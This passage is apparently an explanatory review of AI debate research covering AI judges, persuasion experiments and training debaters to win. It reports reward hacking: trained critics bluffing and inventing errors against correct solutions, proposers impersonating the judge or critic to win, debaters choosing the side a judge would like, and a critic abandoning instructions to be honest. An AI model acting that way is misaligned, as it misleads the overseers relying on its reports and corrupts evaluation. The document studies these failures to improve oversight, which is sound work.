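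### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, and the results were mixed. In the simplest version, each model gave its own answer before and after reading the debate:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
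| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly misses the usual threshold.

Most of these models still gave far better verdicts than people did, because they started with much more knowledge. The researchers suggest that this is also why debate helped the models less. In their view, the relevant facts were probably in the training data, so the models had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

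Much of the error by the three small models at the bottom of the table came from the order of the arguments rather than from anything the debaters wrote. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

Other AI judges have done better. Rahman and colleagues told models to judge COVID-19 debates as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time. Models without such a persona scored 69.8%, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

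### When wrong views win in a panel

Carro and colleagues also built panels of three or seven AI judges. They told some judges to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges read a debate, answered, discussed their answers and answered again.

In uniform panels of three that didn't have to agree, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. Being outnumbered wasn't the only reason, because minority judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Those who had started from a true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, even though they had reported higher confidence, while those who had started from a false belief corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

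This suggests that wrong positions could be more persuasive, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the difference isn't statistically significant, and the researchers suggest the model may instead have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more stubbornly. The judges were also discussing a case as equals, and no one was rewarded for exposing a mistake, so the result is more relevant to how juries should work than to whether a debater can get away with lying.

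The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five models and gave each judge a different persona. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered that of uniform panels. This fits the theoretical warning that a jury with shared biases can amplify them, though the experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas.

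Requiring uniform panels to agree lowered their accuracy. When most of the judges started with a true belief, the panel's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong.

### Persuasion without an opponent

The debaters in these experiments had strict word limits. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more persuasive AI can be without such limits. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

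The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models moved it another 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

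AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group did, while professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

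Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of opinion change than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These experiments don't show that AI would fool a debate judge. Nobody argued for the other side, and the political positions had no correct answer, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. The experiments are closer to consultancy, and they help explain why consultancy goes wrong. People who hear only one side can't screen out false claims by themselves. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to do this, and an AI opponent can write as quickly as the AI it is arguing against.

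But an opponent may need several sentences to refute a false claim that took one sentence to make. Against 37 claims, it would have to leave many unanswered or give the judge far more to read. Khan and colleagues limited a whole debate to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, so their judges never faced that many claims. The word limits may be part of why debate worked.

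When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who rules right after an exchange is therefore ruling when its influence is strongest.

Some evidence comes from contests in which both sides speak. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. This is a much narrower lead than AI had in one-sided conversations, but Llama was older and weaker than most of the models Hackenburg and colleagues used, so having an opponent may not explain the difference.

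## Are AI judges fooled?

Unsound arguments mislead AI judges. But when debaters haven't been trained to win, the judges more often accept a wrong answer than are persuaded by a false objection to a right one. How much a debate helps the judges depends heavily on which models fill the roles.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 playing both debaters. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than when they answer alone.

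Judges were more accurate after a debate than alone when only the debaters could read the source article, except for Gemma. Giving the judge the article improved accuracy even more. On mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, where judge and debaters saw the same material, Gemma was more accurate alone, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate, Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Pro 1.5 was less accurate after a debate. Kenton and colleagues trust the GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 results most, because Gemma was probably too weak to benefit from a debate and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. The evidence for GPT-3.5's gain is still weak, since its p-value was 0.037 and it was one of many comparisons.

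These judges also did no better after three rounds of debate than after one. Telling them to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges' own reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters.

An opponent helped most when the first model could choose which side to argue. In open consultancy, where that model argued unopposed, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When another model argued back, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same when nothing was hidden from the judge. Adding an opponent still improves a training reward if false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

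### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied the problem again in May 2026 with much stronger models. Their critic could agree or disagree with the proposer, and both wrote further speeches before a weaker model judged the solution. They compared this setup with open consultancy.

The code tasks were 976 problems from programming contests, and a program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Working alone, the debaters solved 61% to 74% of the problems in their domain, and the judges solved 13% to 65%.

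The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1, which weighs right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often an AI reviewer found that the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict. Qwen and gpt-oss are open models from Alibaba and OpenAI, and the numbers in their names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
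|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points in those pairs.

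Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of all its verdicts under consultancy and 8.3% under debate. The share fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen judge. False rejections did not rise in any of the three pairs. Adding a second consultant with its own solution didn't produce the same benefit in the two Qwen pairs, so the gain on code doesn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

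A critic that is free to agree can also help a judge avoid rejecting correct solutions, which a critic that had to object to everything could not do. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, 21% of its verdicts were false rejections. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, under 1% were.

### What the critic knows and what the judge does

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is on its own, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

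In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but only three pairs gained, so that advantage isn't enough. The pairs differed in the critic's lead over the judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's score after it had seen the critic came within three points of the critic's own.

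That closeness suggests that the critic's ability limits how much the judge can gain. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, the same 122B model that had played the debaters. It scored 80.5 under consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the original judge, but the two scored almost the same under debate, 83.7 and 83.3. Debate had raised the weaker judge to roughly the stronger model's level, but it added only 3.3 points for the stronger judge.

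Part of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy came from the wording of the instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example before ruling. This led the judge to invent faults. In one case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge ruled that it would overwrite the last item in a list whenever an index equalled −1, even though the preceding line of code rules out that case. With simpler instructions, the same judge scored eight points higher under consultancy and about the same under debate, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. The simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read.

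One of the code problems is an example of useful checking. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of linked points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that are too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no fault and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with *n* points has a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this minimum itself and made up a three-point case that neither debater had tried. The case asked for a total below 5, but the program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

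The gpt-oss judge behaved very differently, doing its own checking in only 16% of its correct verdicts when it saw just the solution and the critic's opening statement, compared with 31% in full debates. In the smaller Qwen pair, the judge did its own checking in 25% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the critic's opening. These judges checked less because another model had already given an opinion.

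However, their macro-F1 scores hardly changed. They seem to have replaced their own work with the opinion of a critic that was about equally reliable. This did little damage here, but such a judge would be vulnerable to a critic with an incentive to raise false objections.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition matters more than the other. The pairs that gained also contained the most capable models.

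### Objections to correct answers

The published counts also show how often critics make spurious objections when they haven't been trained to win. On the logic puzzles, critics disagreed with 1% to 3% of correct solutions. On code, they disagreed with 4% to 5% in two pairs and 16% in the smaller Qwen pair. Critics missed real errors far more often, approving 22% to 53% of wrong solutions.

In one spurious critique, the critic traced a correct program by hand but skipped the line that reduces a counter at the end of each pass, so it got −1 where the program prints 3. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. In another case, the critic worked out a puzzle's rule correctly and predicted the same row of cells as the proposer. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and complained of an illegal colour. It stood by the complaint after the proposer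 quoted the row.

Elasky and colleagues think false objections are more common on code because they are easier to make plausible there. A judge that doesn't run the program may accept a neat but wrong trace of its execution, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples the judge can see.

Rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, although they are supposed to expose such errors. Adding them to the critic's opening left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairs that gained, and 93.6% for gpt-oss. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdicts more often, switching 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but its error rate stayed about the same.

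This is only weak evidence against the theory that a reply will expose a lie. In most of these debates the critic was not attacking a correct solution, so the proposer had little to refute. Rebuttals might matter more if the debaters had more to gain from deception.

### The same test on mathematics

The researchers left mathematics out of the May paper because answer keys there cover only the final answer, not the argument. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairs on competition mathematics anyway. The judges' macro-F1 scores, out of 100, were:

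| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate did better than consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, bringing the total to five gains in eight comparisons. The gpt-oss result shows that the same two models can gain from debate on one kind of task but not on another.

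But all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than when they saw only the solution. Much of debate's lead on mathematics therefore comes from consultancy making the judges worse. For gpt-oss, a full debate was no better than showing it only the solution. Only the larger Qwen judge scored higher with a critic than without one. The researchers also read transcripts and found that consultancy led the less capable judges into false agreement far more often than the other formats did.

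The June post also reports that the judges' recall, a measure of how many cases they identified correctly, was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen judge, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smallest judge. Some of this drop must come from the questions, since a problem that misleads the critic is probably hard for the judge too. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the judges were probably often just accepting the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

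This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same Qwen judge did some checking in 98% of its correct verdicts on code. Perhaps the judge does check, but uses the check the critic suggested and so repeats the critic's mistake. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts more evenly, so debate might look better just because it makes judges accept fewer solutions. Elasky and colleagues calculated what random guessing would score if it accepted as many solutions as the judge did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the effect accounted for about one point of the 14-point gain. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, also rose by 6 to 14 points in all five successful comparisons.

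The same reader objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, and Elasky and colleagues accepted the point. Their results show that an honest second opinion can help a weak judge, but they provide much less evidence about a critic rewarded for defeating the proposer.

All of these tasks have clear answers. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tested debate on a messier task, searching AI research projects for deliberate sabotage, and found little or no benefit over a lone judge.

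### Speaking second and arguing sincerely

Some things that sway AI judges are unrelated to whether an argument is sound. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied two of them, speaking order and the debater's own beliefs, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Four models debated one another over three rounds on 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, judged the debates.

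When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by far more than chance would explain in all but one pairing. The second speaker can answer the other side's closing argument without facing a reply, so an unsound rebuttal is especially hard to catch in that position.

Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between debates with alternating turns and debates in which both sides wrote at once. This is compatible with an advantage for the second speaker. If the truthful debater speaks second half the time, that advantage would raise accuracy in some debates and lower it in others, and the average may hardly change. Judges may also rely less on order when they can work out the answer.

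The direction of the bias varies between judges. The small models that judged debates about unfamiliar science in 2026 strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Randomising the order stops one side from always having the advantage, but it doesn't correct the individual verdicts that the order decided. In the 2024 experiments, holding each debate in both orders did not make the average verdict more accurate.

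To find out what the debaters believed, Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times and again in different words, and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that sincere debaters won more often because the judge already agreed with them. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so its own opinions probably decided many of the verdicts. The debaters' opinions also overlapped, and the judge may have shared them. For example, whenever a question set obeying the law against keeping a promise, the debaters put the law first. Since these questions have no answer key, a win for the sincere side is not necessarily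 a correct verdict.

The researchers also had GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for that model's view and one against it, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they offered more evidence and attacked the other side more. Rewarding arguments that look well made could therefore favour those that contradict the model's own view.

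Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers described the judge to a debater as someone whose opinions conflicted with its own, the debater frequently chose the side the judge would like. Without such a description, debaters rarely abandoned their own view.

### When a judge should change its mind

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) argues that a decision-maker should be open to compelling legal arguments without being overly impressionable, and a debate judge needs the same balance. The study focuses on hard legal questions, where persuasion matters most. It compares the models' judgments of argument strength with those of human experts, and tests whether legal content or rhetorical form persuades more.

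The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a finding that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". This alone doesn't mean bad arguments fooled them, because on a hard legal question the more persuasive argument may also be the better one.

Questions with known answers make it possible to separate the two. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which eight models disagreed. About half of each model's original answers were right. The researchers then challenged each answer with another model's, which was always correct if the original was wrong.

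In one version, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them, as a judge would. In the others, the challenge arrived as a user's reply to the answer the model had just given. Some replies contained the other model's full reasoning, some had half of it removed, and some gave only a different answer. The averages across the eight models were:

| Form of the challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
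|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Reply with half the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| Formal reply with only an answer | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The same reasoning persuaded seven of the eight models more often as a reply than in a side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave up 80% of its right answers when the reasoning came as a reply and 43% when it saw both answers together. GPT-4o mini was the exception, giving up 27% after a reply and 36% in the side-by-side comparison. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was not significant.

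More reasoning made a formal reply more persuasive, even when its conclusion was wrong. But the most effective challenge simply stated an answer without any reasoning, and the models accepted that answer in most cases, whether it was right or wrong.

Under every form of challenge, the models corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up right ones. But a judge that starts out mostly right can still end up less accurate. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions at first, somebody challenges every answer, and the average rates in the table apply. The judge would then be right about 66% of the time after side-by-side comparisons, and only 38% of the time after replies that just state another answer.

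The wording of a challenge matters a great deal, and Kim and Khashabi tried only a few fixed wordings on models that are now old. A judge in a debate usually reads a finished transcript, which is closer to the side-by-side comparison than to a user's reply. The risk is greater in protocols where the judge gives an answer and a debater then challenges it directly. Kim and Khashabi recommend putting the dispute to the model as a comparison in a new session, but even in that format the models gave up nearly a third of their right answers.

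## Does training models to win teach them to write unsound rebuttals?

In two experiments from 2026, researchers trained critics to win arguments about mathematics, and both critics learned to attack correct solutions. The proposers' solutions still improved in both experiments, so it's unclear how much harm the critics did.

Most of the AI debaters described so far were not trained to win debates, and the false objections they made were usually mistakes. Training to win changes this because it reinforces whatever wins. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several critiques of the same answer, the judge scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write critiques like the ones that scored well. A critique that wins by bluffing earns the same reward as one that wins by finding a real error.

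Suppose a critic can either check an answer carefully or bluff, by announcing with great confidence that the answer contains a fatal flaw. Careful checking wins 80% of the time against wrong answers and 10% of the time against correct ones. Bluffing wins 40% of the time against either. If 70% of the answers are correct, careful checking wins

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%

of debates, so training favours bluffing. If only 30% of the answers are correct, careful checking wins 59% and training favours that instead. A critic that knows which answers are correct can do better than either, by exposing the errors in wrong answers and bluffing about correct ones. With 70% of the answers correct, this wins 52% of debates.

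The proposer can also learn to bluff, and the critic is there to prevent it. Debate training can therefore cause false acceptances when the proposer hacks the judge and false rejections when the critic does.

### Early attempts

In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on its model Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. For each question, the model wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, without seeing the opposing argument. The judge, also based on Claude 2, compared the two. The winning argument earned a reward and the losing one a penalty of the same size.

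The arguments became more convincing during training. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite the same training. But verdicts weren't clearly more accurate when both debaters were more skilled, so most of the improvement probably came from training the judge. A gap in skill between the two debaters also seriously affected accuracy, so a skilled liar could often beat a less skilled honest debater.

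*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training only the debaters made the judge four percentage points more accurate, although the training did not reward the debaters for accuracy. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. Trained consultants also convinced the judge more often, 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

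After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The researchers also tested a second judge, GPT-4o, that had played no part in the training. Its verdicts on the different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the first judge's. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

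We can't learn much about rebuttals from these results, because there is little sign that the debaters had learned to refute anything, soundly or not, though they had learned to present more evidence. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, produced verdicts as accurate as debates with two speeches per side.

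### A critic that condemned everything

One of the 2026 experiments, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic. It used the harder problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model without access to the answer key.

In the shorter of two formats, the judge ruled right after the critique. In the longer one, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then had another turn. Each turn could be up to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words.

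After about 50 steps of training in the longer format, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to repeatedly call every solution inadequate, in harsh, emotional language, without identifying an error. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn, which left the proposer with nothing to answer, and then declare the solution wrong in its final turn.

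The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. With Llama as the judge, the proposer did better with a critic than without one, though not as well as a proposer trained on the answer key. With the Qwen model itself as the judge, the critic's tactics became established more slowly, and training with a critic made no clear difference to accuracy.

Training compares the proposer's attempts at the same problem with one another. If the critic won every debate, all the attempts would earn zero and the proposer would learn nothing. But when the judge rejects most correct solutions and most wrong ones, the correct ones can still earn more, as in the earlier worked example, so the proposer can keep learning, though more slowly.

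The evidence for better solutions is weaker than the evidence for the critic's bad behaviour. The researchers reported only one training run for each setup and put more work into the instructions for debate than for the run without a critic. Accuracy also rose without a critic, so the experiment didn't test whether a critic can stop a proposer from getting worse. The spurious critiques are easy to see in the transcripts and appeared with both judges.

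The researchers blamed the game's design, in which the critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution and always had the last word.

### Selecting the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* selection to test whether a critic needs to get better at winning at all. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The total was over 52,000 texts per problem, at a cost of about $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, used each exchange to estimate the probability that the solution was correct.

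With so many samples, the researchers could calculate what each player would do under more or less pressure to win. Rank *N* solutions by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to *N* for the highest. Best-of-*n* then picks the solution with rank *r* with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being picked, compared with 2% when *n* = 1. Critiques are ranked in the opposite order, so selection favours those that damage the solution most. The proposer then selects among solutions by their average score against these critiques.

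The researchers tested 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, each of which the model had solved in at most 60% of its attempts. Adding a critic reversed the accuracy loss that selection had caused on programs and also helped on proofs. But selecting the critic's most damaging critiques, with *n* = 10, did not measurably change the solutions' accuracy on any of the three tasks.

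Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. To check whether the extra rounds helped just by adding more text, the researchers gave a proposer with no critic a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Results on some problems differed from the averages. Selecting stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critiques included no such input, and selection made the results worse.

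One of Arcadia Alignment's examples of a successful critique is unsound. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network, and the program used a wrong formula. A weak critique put the answer for a centre with two neighbours at 6, which matched the formula, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique put the answer for the same case at 4 and rejected the formula, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

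The correct answer is 5. The first two moves always go to one neighbour and back, and reaching the other neighbour from the centre takes three more on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails on this case, but its own calculation was also wrong. If the program had answered 5, the same calculation would have supported an equally confident critique of a correct solution.

In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking out the most damaging one added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. An average is less sensitive to one critique that happens to fool the judge.

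But selection is a much weaker pressure than training because it can only choose among things the model already writes. If a trick appears in one critique in a thousand, a pool of 50 critiques has about a 5% chance of containing it. The Qwen experiment used 512 debates in each training step, so a trick that rare would appear about once every two steps, and training could make it more common each time. Selection also can't produce a habit that helps on every problem, such as the Qwen critic's harsh language.

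Sonnet also wrote its critiques without reasoning first, to save money. It often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one too. A critic that reasons before writing might gain more from selection.

### Longer training with short critiques

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more encouraging result in August 2026. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

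Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved only briefly and then fell. It tried to impersonate the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared problems flawed. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer learned to please the judge even faster.

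Adding a critic prevented most of this. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the impersonation did not develop. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy rose by the two percentage points described earlier, to a peak of 74.7%, and then stayed level instead of falling.

Debate's two-point lead at the peak is less certain than the difference afterwards. The researchers counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes them too confident that debate's peak is higher. The later decline without a critic is much larger than that lead. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and partly because the researchers had to slow learning to keep training stable with two players.

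The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and these critiques convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

In their standard instructions, the researchers told the critic to be honest, confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. In another version, they told the critic to make the strongest case it could against every solution, and it ended up behaving the same way. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for winning can undo an instruction to be honest.

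The encouraging results also depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. A critic that always wins gives the proposer nothing to learn from, but that alone would explain a plateau in accuracy, not a drop. Perhaps the few solutions that still won did so for reasons other than being correct.

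To prevent this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

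A word limit constrains good critiques as well as bad ones. Fifty words are enough to explain that a 25% rise applies to the reduced price of a coat, but may not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long proof to a judge who doesn't follow the proof.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve most of the problems itself, so it had to rely more on what the players told it.

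Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline but also did a lot of harm. Most of the critic's critiques were bluffs, including the invented quotations described earlier, and they easily swayed the judge. Most of its valid critiques only caught copying mistakes.

When the proposer could answer the critique, the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable than with a critique alone, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary tests with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because a single critique already kept the verdicts reliable.

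The proposer's rebuttals relied partly on rhetoric, using capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge's short assessments went back to discussing the mathematics. The rebuttals may have helped by giving the judge a reason to doubt the critic's bluffs, so that the judge had to look at the solution. Kenton and colleagues don't know the mechanism, and they call the result only a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

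They also tested players that start out dishonest, by telling the proposer to give wrong answers that looked right. At first it obeyed, but after about 20% of the training it was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems normally. It eventually became about as accurate as a proposer with ordinary instructions, presumably because a correct solution was the easier way to win.

Training did not correct a dishonest critic in the same way. The researchers told the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict each time. It kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge kept accepting them. The difference makes sense because a critic facing a correct solution has no honest way to win, whereas a proposer can always try to win by giving a correct solution.

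The proposer improved about as much with this dishonest critic as with a normal one. As in the Qwen experiment, the judge's verdicts got worse while the solutions got better.

### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried several other ways of protecting the judge. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the model's mathematics.

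Allowing draws in debate did no better than having no critic, and neither did using a ready-made critic that did not learn during training. The researchers take the second result as a sign that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment, which found that a fixed critic was enough. The results may differ because the proposers were under different amounts of optimization pressure. In Arcadia Alignment's test, the proposer picks from 50 existing solutions and can't learn what the critic tends to miss. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn this and exploit it on every problem, and a fixed critic can't adapt. If this explanation is right, best-of-*n* tests will tend to make fixed critics look better than they are. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of critic under both best-of-*n* selection and training with the same models.

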